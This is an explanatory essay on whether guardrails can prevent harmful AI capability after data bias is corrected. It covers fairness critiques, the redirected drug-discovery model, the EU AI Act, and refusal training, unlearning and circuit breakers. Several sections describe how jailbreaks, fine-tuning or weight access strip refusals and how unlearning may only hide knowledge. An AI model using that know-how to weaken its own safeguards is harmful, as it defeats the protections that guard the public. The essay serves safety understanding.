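# Can guardrails prevent harmful AI capabilities once bias in the training data is corrected?

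## What the question asks: biased data, harmful capability and guardrails

Guardrails are measures meant to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon or code for breaking into a computer. Developers build some into the AI model and place others around it. Data bias, a separate problem, is a skew in the training data that makes a system err more often, or more harmfully, for some groups of people than for others. A face-recognition program that misidentifies women more often than men may have this problem. A chatbot can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen without having this problem, since its answer may be equally accurate for everyone who asks.

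Biased data and harmful capability are easy to confuse because both can start with what is in the data. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) complained that the phrase "biased data" covers too many issues to help anyone find a solution. The question here assumes that a developer has already corrected the bias, so the system works equally well for different groups. Unless something stops it, the system then also works as well for a person who means harm as for anyone else.

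### How developers make a model, and where bias enters

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. The weights determine how the model behaves, and training the model means adjusting them.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages, which often overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then begin pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that mistake less likely. The result is a base model, which contains information on a broad range of subjects but which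 developers have not yet adapted to a particular use.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Developers also use fine-tuning to shape how a model behaves, for instance by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for the kind they prefer. Fine-tuning on examples that teach a model to decline harmful requests is called refusal training. The last step is deployment, in which the developer connects the model to a chat window, web access and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful content, then lets people use the resulting system. ChatGPT, for example, was the system around the model GPT-5.

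Bias can enter at nearly every step, and concern about it predates these methods. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, cites Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 definition of biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against individuals or groups. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a wider definition that also counts systematic errors in favour of a worldview. Political slant matters too, but it is a separate subject from the one discussed here.

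Suresh and Guttag distinguish six ways bias can enter an AI system. The data may accurately record an unequal world. It may under-represent some people. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a program trained on it did worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India. The data may also measure a stand-in for what matters, such as arrests instead of crimes. Developers may fit a single model to groups that differ, test it on an unrepresentative sample, or release it to people who use it in ways nobody planned for. Changing the training data does not fix either of the last two problems.

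### Correcting the data

Suppose a program that detects smiles is trained on 900 photographs of men and 100 of women, and it misses women's smiles more often. Its developer can rebalance the training set by drawing equal numbers from each group, or reweight it so that an error on a woman's photograph counts nine times as much during training as an error on a man's. She can also collect 800 more photographs of women. In Suresh and Guttag's version of this example, the engineer collects the extra photographs and the program improves.

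Her colleague then tries the same remedy on a program that predicts job candidates' suitability, and nothing changes. His data consists of ratings by human assessors who had marked women down, and more ratings from the same source contain the same prejudice. The example is invented, but it shows why somebody has to check for each application whether the bias has been corrected. For the rest of the argument, we can assume that it has and ask what problems remain.

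Developers who correct a skew in the training data may also filter it at the same stage, removing chosen material so that the model never learns it. Both operations are called "curation", but correcting a skew is not meant to remove harmful knowledge. A collection of virology papers can draw on patients from every continent and still teach virology. Much of that knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, and Bengio and colleagues note that a model trained on such papers might be better able to assist with potentially harmful biology.

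### A model that cannot answer and a model that declines

Suppose a person asks two models the same dangerous question about a virus, once each, and gets no useful answer from either. One model has the knowledge but was trained to refuse. The other was never trained on the relevant material, so its answer is vague or wrong.

Researchers distinguish between capability, which is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to, and propensity, which is what it tends to do when asked in the ordinary way. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment, makes a similar distinction between the tasks a model can complete and the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. Refusal training changes propensity, but the capability may remain. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, and it can bring out little in a model that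 lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models by filtering text on dual-use biology out of the pretraining data.

The distinction also has a mathematical form. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a formula that designers of examinations use to relate a candidate's ability to the difficulty of a question:

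P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply failure changes to success as capability increases. Greater capability never lowers the chance of success, which is one half when capability equals difficulty. When a = 1, a model whose capability is two units above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time.

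A propensity behaves differently, because too much and too little can both spoil the result. For this case the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the task goes well, and A scales the peak to 1. For example, suppose a system that likes red must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly. In tests on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The tests covered mild tendencies, such as risk aversion and introversion, so the result supports measuring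 capability and propensity separately but doesn't directly show how models respond to dangerous requests.

Biased data can leave a system without an ability or skew how it uses one it has. The smile detector that misses women lacks an ability, and the added photographs make it more capable. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that can assign staff to tasks well but skews its choices by gender or age. Correcting that bias lets the system use the capability it already had.

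Harmful capability is harder to measure than the definitions suggest. A model that fails a test may still have the capability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists this among the limits of testing, because models sometimes have capabilities that researchers have not noticed. Compliance does not prove ability either, since a damaged model may agree to every dangerous request and produce nonsense. For that reason, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a standard set of tests for altered models, counts an attack as successful only if harmful compliance rises while the model's general abilities stay largely intact.

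### Three levels of access

How much a person can do to a guardrail depends on how much of the model they can access. A closed model runs only on servers belonging to its provider or the provider's partners. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. In an intermediate arrangement, the provider fine-tunes a closed model on examples that the customer sends in. Bengio and colleagues gave GPT-5 as an example of this arrangement in February 2026.

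| Level of access | What the person can change | Guardrails the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Using a closed model | The request | Everything built into the weights; filters on requests and answers; monitoring and closing of accounts; later repairs |
| Fine-tuning a closed model through its provider | The request and, through the examples, the weights | Screening of the examples; the training procedure; checks and repairs afterwards; filters and monitoring once the model runs |
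| Holding the weights | The weights and all the software around them | Only what the developer built in before release, with no means of enforcing it |

In the middle row, the customer never sees the weights, but the training changes them, and the model's refusal training is stored there. Researchers call a change to a model's weights or internal activity "tampering" if it weakens the guardrails, even by accident. For example, a firm that fine-tunes a model on harmless business documents may weaken its refusals without intending to or noticing. The provider can still reject training examples and monitor what the altered model does.

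There is no such second line of defence against someone who holds the weights. Hossain and colleagues classify defences by when they act, and find that those used during or after fine-tuning rely on a provider controlling the process. Only protections built in before release remain with the model. Release is also irreversible. A hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere, and the developer cannot make anyone install a correction.

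Anyone who stole the weights of a closed model would have the same access as someone who downloaded an open one, and closed models are on average more capable. According to Bengio and colleagues, no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. They also report that the leading open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent tests, so a guardrail that depends on closed access may protect a given level of capability only temporarily.

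### Three claims to test separately

The title question contains three claims, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence for another.

1. Correcting bias in the training data leaves harmful capability in place.
2. Further training can restore harmful capability or increase it.
3. Guardrails can nevertheless prevent harm.

The claim about bias rests mainly on reasoning about what a correction changes in a system and on cases where an accurate system did damage. We can argue from these that the correction does not target the dangerous capability. To show that the capability is unchanged, researchers would have to train the same model on biased and on corrected data and measure how well each version performs dangerous tasks.

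Theory offers reasons why a guardrail might be shallow enough for further training to undo. In experiments, researchers train a guarded model further and compare its behaviour before and after. "Restore" and "increase" need different measurements. A model that starts answering questions it used to refuse has become more willing to answer, but it may have had the knowledge all along. Evidence that it has learned something would be correct answers where it used to guess. Both kinds of experiment show what is possible with a certain amount of data and computing, but only observation can show how often anyone does it outside the laboratory.

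Whether guardrails prevent harm is the hardest of the three to test. In adversarial tests, specialists try to get past a guardrail. If they succeed, it can fail, but if they don't, other people or the same people with more time still might. Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. The comparison group usually has access to the internet. Researchers cannot ethically run such a trial through to a real attack. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, says in its interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that the end-to-end risk is really hard to test and that her field relies on "snapshots". Records of actual misuse can show what happens outside trials, but they include only the misuse that somebody noticed.

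### What "prevent" can mean

Strictly speaking, preventing harmful help means making it impossible. A model that lacks the dangerous knowledge comes closest, but O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool. A guardrail that removes knowledge may therefore leave a model able to help someone who has the right documents.

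A more modest aim is to make harmful help harder to get. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for the effort, data and computing it takes to undo a guardrail. This is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on who is trying. A guardrail that takes a skilled person a week to remove will stop a bored teenager but may not delay a government laboratory. Attackers also face obstacles outside the model. Guerra points out that information is one small step towards a biological attack, after which the attacker must still obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent. RAND's strategy is therefore to make the whole process harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Guerra doubts that fully tamper-resistant models will ever exist, and adds that closed models can be tampered with too.

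Harm may also become less likely because misuse is detectable. Monitoring lets a provider close an account or alert the authorities before an attempt has got far, and the prospect of being traced may deter some people from starting. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, published in October 2026, opens with the previous month's revelation that people had used Claude, Anthropic's closed model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons. This was a failure of prevention in the strict sense, but it may count as a partial success for detection, depending on how early the use was discovered and how much similar use went unseen. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer has no conversations to inspect, so nobody can detect the misuse until the person orders materials or otherwise acts where someone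 can see it.

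## The argument that unbiased data does not make a system harmless

Some critics of AI accept that developers can correct skewed training data but doubt that this makes the system safe. Powles and Nissenbaum (2018), in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people pay too much attention to bias, for three reasons. They regard bias as a social problem, so a computational fix hides its causes. They think even a successful fix can do harm. They also worry that searching for fixes distracts people from asking whether anyone should build these systems at all.

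Their example of a damaging success is a face-recognition system that works poorly on women of colour, partly because the training data contains too few of them. The designers can add photographs of these women until the system works equally well for everyone, but this also improves a surveillance tool and makes the women easier to track.

The point about social causes is old outside computing. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, observes that sociologists who study inequality have long had more specific terms than "bias" for the same processes. The point about successful remedies matters more here because it holds even if the bias has been corrected.

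West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) make a similar argument in *Discriminating Systems*, an AI Now Institute report. Police often use face recognition for surveillance, which falls hardest on poor people and communities of colour, so they ask who gains when the technology "works" for everyone. They quote the writer Zoé Samudzi, who argues that "it is not social progress to make black people equally visible to software" that the state will turn against them.

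They also describe transgender drivers whose Uber accounts were suspended because the company's face check failed to recognise them. The error harmed the drivers by keeping them from working. But in one attempt to make software better at recognising people during transition, researchers collected transgender people's YouTube videos without their consent. Letting drivers prove their identity another way might have solved the problem without new surveillance.

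Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Correcting data bias changes which people a system gets wrong, and how often.
2. In some uses, a system harms people by getting them right.
3. Fewer errors do nothing to prevent that harm, and they extend it to people whom the system used to miss.
4. Therefore a system trained on unbiased data can still be harmful, and it can harm some people more than the biased version did.

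West and colleagues go further than this conclusion and write that "Some systems should not be built at all." To conclude that about a system, we must also assume that no rule about how people use it could keep its harm within acceptable limits. That assumption is plausible for one of their examples, software that supposedly detects a person's sexual orientation from a photograph, but much less plausible for a phone that recognises its owner.

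### A lethal system that passes its audit

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satire written as a conference paper, applies the argument to an extreme, invented case. A company called Logan-Nolan Industries wants to turn elderly people into food. Its algorithm searches social-media and communications data for people with few social connections, a second program picks out those who look older than 60, and drones collect them. The fictional researchers then audit the system for fairness, accountability and transparency, three standards that real researchers use to judge algorithms.

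The audit finds that the algorithm is biased. It tags 44.6% of white men for mulching but only 11.2% of African-American women, and the rates for transgender and non-binary people are in the low single digits. The engineers collect data on 3,000 more people, mainly from the groups that the algorithm had overlooked, and it then tags between 41.2% and 56.9% of every group. The rate for white men is still 44.6%, so the results are fairer only because the algorithm now tags more people in the other groups for mulching.

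To make the system accountable, the drone gives each person ten seconds to dispute the decision. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if they succeed the company provides a replacement pensioner at a discount. To make it transparent, the drone lists the data behind its decision, including how many birthday cards the person received.

The satire refutes the claim that any system meeting these standards is ethical. An invented counterexample is enough for that, but it doesn't show how often real auditors make the same mistake. The paper also defines fairness as an even spread of mistakes across groups, while its tables give the share of each group that the algorithm selects. These measures are different, because an algorithm could select equal shares of two groups and still make most of its mistakes in one of them. The satire's argument holds under either definition, since neither requires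 checking whether the company should be selecting anybody.

### What a fairness constraint leaves open

The same gap is visible in the mathematics. Training usually minimises a number called the loss, which is high when a system does its assigned task badly. A developer who wants the system to treat two groups equally can add a condition, known as a fairness constraint:

choose f to minimise L(f), subject to |m_A(f) − m_B(f)| ≤ ε

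Here f is the system and L(f) is its loss. The terms m_A(f) and m_B(f) are the shares of groups A and B that the system gets wrong, and ε is the largest gap between them that the developer will accept. The constraint limits the difference in error rates between the groups but doesn't change the objective, L. If someone swaps the task for a harmful one, the system can do it and still satisfy the same constraint. The task also determines what counts as an error, so for Logan-Nolan Industries, sparing a lonely pensioner counts as one.

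All mathematical definitions of fairness that compare rates between groups have this limit. A broader, everyday idea of fairness might well rule out some objectives, but then somebody has to judge the objective directly.

Suppose a government photographs 10,000 protesters, half from group A and half from group B, and searches for their faces in a database that contains all of them. The recogniser misses 5% of group A and 35% of group B, so it identifies 4,750 people from A and 3,250 from B, or 8,000 in all. The developer then corrects the recogniser so that it misses 1% of each group. It now identifies 4,950 people from each, or 9,900 in all. Of the 1,900 newly identified protesters, 1,700 are from group B, whose members the recogniser used to miss more often.

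| Version of the recogniser | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Gap | Protesters identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 35% | 30 points | 8,000 |
| Corrected | 1% | 1% | 0 | 9,900 |
| Equally poor for both | 35% | 35% | 0 | 6,500 |
| Switched off | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The last three versions satisfy the constraint exactly, although one identifies nearly everybody and another identifies nobody. Whether the correction is good for group B depends on facts that are not in the table. If the government plans to arrest the protesters, the correction puts 1,700 more people from group B in danger. If a rescue service uses the same recogniser to identify 10,000 earthquake survivors, the correction reunites up to 1,700 more of them with their families.

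The example simplifies by assuming that the developer can fix the misses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software from many developers, attributes misses largely to photo quality. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, poor lighting can make a system miss dark-skinned people more often, and a badly angled camera can do the same for very tall or short people. In such cases the developer may need better photos as well as better training data.

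### Misses, false matches and how far errors have fallen

The protest example involves only misses, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person. The opposite error, a false match, links photographs of two different people. The two errors often hurt different people. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives the example of a photograph from a crime scene. If the software misses, the person in the photograph may escape further investigation, which harms the public if that person is guilty. If the software makes a false match, an innocent person may come under suspicion.

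"Correcting the bias" can therefore mean reducing either false matches or misses for a group that the software works badly for. Fewer false matches protect the group's members from mistaken suspicion, while fewer misses make them easier to find, which helps or harms them depending on who is looking. A system declares a match when the similarity between two faces reaches a chosen threshold, so raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. Most systems use one threshold for everybody, so one group can have both more false matches and fewer misses than another.

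Facial recognition systems now fail to match photographs much less often. Baker (2022), in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, cites a 2012 study in which the best commercial systems failed to match about 5.5% of photographs of men, 10.5% of photographs of women and 11.3% of photographs of Black people. He reports that by 2018, NIST found error rates below 0.2% when lighting, focus and other conditions were good. At US border checks, the error rate for women fell from 1.7% in 2017 to 0.2% in 2019.

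More recently, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) put errors in NIST's evaluations at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions. It also found that error rates had roughly halved every two years in some evaluations. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition software, says it made over 40% fewer errors in NIST's latest test of identification at borders than with its 2025 entry.

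These figures come from different tests with different photographs, so they do not show a single trend, and all were measured under favourable conditions. The Federation of American Scientists warns that accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, when the software works from surveillance images of people who aren't cooperating. Missing only 1% of a real crowd of protesters would probably be a very good result.

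Differences in false matches have been more persistent, at least in some products. In slides updated in December 2025, NIST highlights a result in which searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the European rate. Among the better results, NIST cites rates no more than three times those for Eastern European women.

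These gaps come partly from the test database, which held about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women. More faces mean more chances of a false match, and NIST cautions against applying the ratios to other databases. But if false matches rise in proportion to the number of faces, the imbalance would explain only about a threefold difference. The rest has to come from how well the software distinguishes people within each group, and NIST names under-representation in training data as one possible cause. Whether the bias has been corrected therefore depends on the product, the photographs and the kind of error.

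### A drug-discovery model that someone redirected

Face recognition used for surveillance can do harm even when it works exactly as its operator intends. A useful system can also do harm if someone changes its objective. The best-known demonstration comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company invited to a Swiss arms-control conference in 2021 to discuss how people might misuse its technology. The researchers had never considered the possibility before, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

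The company had software that proposes new molecules for medicines and avoids toxic ones. For the conference, the researchers changed it to favor toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands of candidates, none of which the researchers made. The candidates included known chemical-warfare agents and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

The demonstration shows how easily someone with the software and the skill to alter it can reverse its purpose. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, notes that the demonstration does not show that the new molecules are as poisonous as predicted. Nobody has tested them, and a computer's prediction of toxicity may be wrong.

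A list of molecules is also far from being a weapon. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, called the demonstration a wake-up call but wanted it seen in context. Methods of making traditional chemical weapons are already known, so an attacker would find it easier to use those than to work out how to make something new. Their judgement carries some weight because one of them, Cédric Invernizzi, helped write up the demonstration and had no obvious reason to play it down.

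Data bias was not a factor in this case, because the software made predictions about molecules, not people. More accurate predictions would help both chemists trying to avoid poisons and anyone trying to find them. Removing the software's ability to predict toxicity would have left it unable to avoid toxic medicines. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes a similar overlap in biological models, where the same model can help design influenza treatments and also serve a harmful purpose.

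### Why correcting bias still matters

Bias seriously harms people whom a system wrongly accuses, though the critics' argument can make it sound like a distraction. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he did not commit after face-recognition software returned him as a possible match. He spent 17 months in custody, and clearing his name took two years. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the video was not pregnant. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, mostly of Black people.

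The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to look for shoplifters. Its staff acted on false matches by confronting customers, expelling some of them and searching an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities. Federal regulators later barred the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

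Better data would have prevented some of these errors, but people also made them worse. A grainy image of a partly hidden face led police to Gatlin, and they had no corroborating evidence. Rite Aid trained its staff poorly and put the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods.

Accurate facial recognition also does a lot of good. The Federation of American Scientists reports that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. In 2023, the FBI and a US charity for missing children used it to help identify or arrest 68 suspected traffickers. An estimated 131 million Americans use it every day, for instance to unlock a phone or a banking app. A system that failed some groups in these settings would deny them a benefit, so correcting it would be a clear improvement.

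West and colleagues accept much of this. They call for more studies of bias in individual systems and agree that better performance may be a necessary step towards including everyone, but they object to stopping there. The argument is therefore a reason to ask what a system is for before collecting more data to improve it, but not a reason to leave a useful system biased.

### Two critics of the case from bias

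Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, by contrast thinks that the bias in face recognition is small and shrinking and that simple precautions can deal with what remains. He points out that many medicines work better in one sex than the other, and that doctors adjust the dose or warn patients without condemning the drug. He would handle face recognition the same way, by having an investigator confirm each match.

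Some of his reasoning about wrongful arrest is weak. He reasonably doubts that being "difficult to recognize" would lead to more false arrests, but that phrase describes missed matches, and wrongful arrests start with false matches. He also says that software often reports a match only when it is 95% probable, but NIST warns that similarity scores "cannot be understood as probabilities" of a match. A human check is also less reliable than he suggests. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the software is often more accurate than people, and it errs on hard cases where people may be unable to spot the mistake.

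His argument about scale is stronger. Nine documented wrongful arrests is a small number compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York's police made with the technology in its first five years of use. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, though, because one is counted only after someone discovers the mistake and traces it to the software.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh also thinks bias is a poor reason to ban face recognition, but he would still restrict it. In *The Troubling Future for Facial Recognition Software*, published in Communications of the ACM, he expects the software eventually to become more accurate and less biased than people. Anyone who had opposed it only because of bias would then have no objection left. He writes that "government agencies will be morally obliged to use facial recognition software" because it will make fewer mistakes.

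Walsh worries about what accurate software makes possible. People in a large crowd used to be anonymous, but now a computer can identify them as they march. In 2018, Chinese police found a wanted man among 60,000 people at a concert, which no team of officers could have done by eye. Walsh argues that the threat to privacy and the right to protest will remain a reason for regulation after the bias is gone. Baker responds at length to the argument about bias but says little about the threat to privacy and protest.

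### Banning a use

A guardrail normally stops a system from doing something other than its proper job. A medical chatbot, for instance, can refuse to explain how to make a poison and still answer medical questions. If the job itself is to identify protesters, a guardrail that prevented the harm would also stop the system from doing its job. The operator could also switch the guardrail off, and in state surveillance the operator is usually the body that critics want to restrain. Some critics prefer to prohibit such uses altogether.

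West and colleagues add that trying to repair such a system can make it seem legitimate. A more diverse set of photographs might do this for software that guesses people's sexual orientation, but it would not make the software acceptable. According to cApStAn's *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*, Powles and Nissenbaum wanted accountability from outside the companies and the power to stop any automated system that does too much harm to society.

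European Union law now prohibits several such uses. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and these are the prohibitions closest to the cases above:

| Prohibited use | Main exceptions |
|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Searches for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorist threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes, normally with prior authorisation |
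| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security-camera footage | None |
| Using faces or other biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Some labelling and sorting of lawfully collected data, including by police |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for human assessments based on verifiable facts about a crime |

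None of these prohibitions has an exception for systems that are accurate or unbiased. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for restricting live face recognition: technical inaccuracies can lead to discrimination, and constant surveillance can discourage people from assembling. The second is Walsh's reason, and it would still apply to a perfect system.

The ban has gaps. If the police in the protest example filmed the crowd and searched the footage a week later, Article 5 would not prohibit the search. The Act classes such searches as high-risk and sets conditions for them, including a bar on untargeted searches with no link to a crime. However, an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or later, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military,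 defence or national-security purposes.

The same amendment adds bans covering AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. These bans extend the approach to image generators, which people are already known to have misused. A generator that could produce a convincing nude picture of anyone, regardless of race or sex, would be free of data bias in the sense used here, but it would still harm the people in the pictures.

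Prohibition also has drawbacks. Baker argued in 2022 that restrictions in American cities and states, together with the stigma of racism, had driven responsible companies out of face recognition and left the market mainly to Chinese and Russian firms. That now looks overstated, since IDEMIA, based in France, claims first place in most scenarios in NIST's 2026 test. His broader point stands, because a ban that is too wide also stops people from using a technology to find missing children. The exceptions in Article 5 are meant to keep some of those benefits, but each leaves room for abuse.

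A legal ban works best against people and organisations with something to lose. A police force answers to the courts, and regulators can fine a company that breaches Article 5 up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Making a nerve agent is already illegal, and Brackmann and colleagues point out that the molecules from the drug-discovery demonstration would count as chemical weapons under existing treaties if anyone used them as such. Another ban is unlikely to deter someone who already intends to break the law, so it matters a great deal whether the AI system provides help.

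## How guardrails work

Some guardrails are changes to the model's weights, and others run around the model on the provider's servers. Large providers usually combine the two. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model and a search for misuse afterwards. A classifier is a separate model that labels material, here as harmful or harmless.

### Refusal training

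After pretraining, a model continues a dangerous text much as it continues any other. Refusal training teaches it to decline dangerous requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one, which for a dangerous request is normally the refusal. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. The original model answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the original model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

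If only the score counted, the chatbot could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly, and it could lose abilities it gained in pretraining. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the earlier model:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here x is a request, y is an answer to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The chatbot in training gives answer y to request x with probability π(y|x), and the earlier model does so with probability π_ref(y|x). E is the average over many requests and the chatbot's answers to them. The average of the logarithm measures how far the chatbot has drifted from the earlier model, and it is zero only when both models give every answer with the same probability. The positive number β sets how heavily drift counts.

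Suppose the earlier model complies with a certain dangerous request 90% of the time and refuses 10%. A refusal scores 1 and compliance 0. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales so that the total is 100%. With β = 0.5, the trained model refuses about 45% of the time. With β = 0.2 it refuses about 94% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it still complies about four times in 10,000. Real training is less exact, but the formula shows that the reward makes refusal more likely while the penalty keeps the model near its old behaviour, so compliance never becomes impossible.

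A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the same trade-off without a reward model. It trains directly on the pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, again compared with the earlier model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) names RLHF and DPO as methods developers use to build guardrails into large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots.

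Anyone who can change a model's weights can remove its refusal training, and a customer who pays the provider for fine-tuning can do so within limits. Tamirisa and colleagues cite work in which refusals broke down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Someone who can only send requests has to find a jailbreak.

The line between answering and refusing can also vary by user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to have an adjustable boundary. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as possibly high-risk.

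### Unlearning

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. Unlearning is an attempt to take it out.

The developer needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the dangerous subject, and the retain set covers what the model should still know. Ordinary training lowers the model's error in predicting text. The simplest kind of unlearning raises the error on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set:

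minimise over θ: −L(θ; forget set) + λ · L(θ; retain set)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is the prediction error, and λ sets how much the retained knowledge matters. The error has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it until the model stops working. Tamirisa and colleagues report the same problem with similar objectives.

A method called RMU works on the model's internal processing instead. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. RMU adjusts the weights so that dangerous text produces meaningless numbers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, write the quantity to minimise as a distance:

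‖h(x) − αv‖

Here h(x) is the representation of a text x from the forget set, v is a fixed random list of numbers, and α is a large constant. The later layers then receive noise instead of information about the subject. Zou and colleagues mention as a drawback that developers have to tune α extensively.

To check whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge, researchers often use the WMDP benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the hazardous kind, so the test can be published without revealing hazardous information. A model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%, the same as random guessing. A much lower score would suggest that the model still has some of the knowledge, because it would need it to avoid the right answers so consistently.

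The model should also do as well as before on everything else, including the harmless parts of the restricted subject, but tests don't always cover those parts. Tamirisa and colleagues left out the restricted subject when they measured what their models had kept. A model could therefore lose ordinary virology along with the dangerous parts, which a vaccine researcher would notice, and still score well.

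A score near 25% shows that the model no longer uses the knowledge when someone asks in the ordinary way, but the knowledge may still be in the weights. Unlearning is meant to restrict a capability, but it may sometimes only hide it. Tamirisa and colleagues say that the unlearning methods before theirs failed against people with access to the weights.

### Circuit breaking

If a jailbreak gets past a refusal, the model usually continues with the harmful answer. Circuit breaking is meant to interrupt that answer while the model is producing it. Like RMU, it changes the weights to scramble representations, but it targets harmful answers in general rather than one field of knowledge.

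Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy on harmful and harmless examples. Many of the harmful examples contain the answer without the request that led to it. The circuit breaker thus depends on the kind of answer taking shape, however someone obtained it, and the developer need not foresee every jailbreak. Training minimises this sum:

c₁ · max(0, cos(h_old(s), h_new(s))) + c₂ · ‖h_old(u) − h_new(u)‖

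In the formula, s is a harmful example and u is a harmless one, while h_old and h_new are their representations in the frozen copy and the copy being trained. The cosine (cos) compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3), for example, have a cosine of 0 because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Training turns the representation of harmful text until it is at right angles to the original and of little use to the later layers. The distance term keeps the representation of harmless text where it was. The weightings c₁ and c₂ change during training, which starts with all the emphasis on disrupting harmful representations and ends with equal emphasis on disrupting those and preserving harmless ones.

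On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, the method cut the rate of harmful compliance from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over nine kinds of attack and one condition with no attack. The model's score on a conversation test fell slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00. The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, and covered only attacks that don't involve retraining the model.

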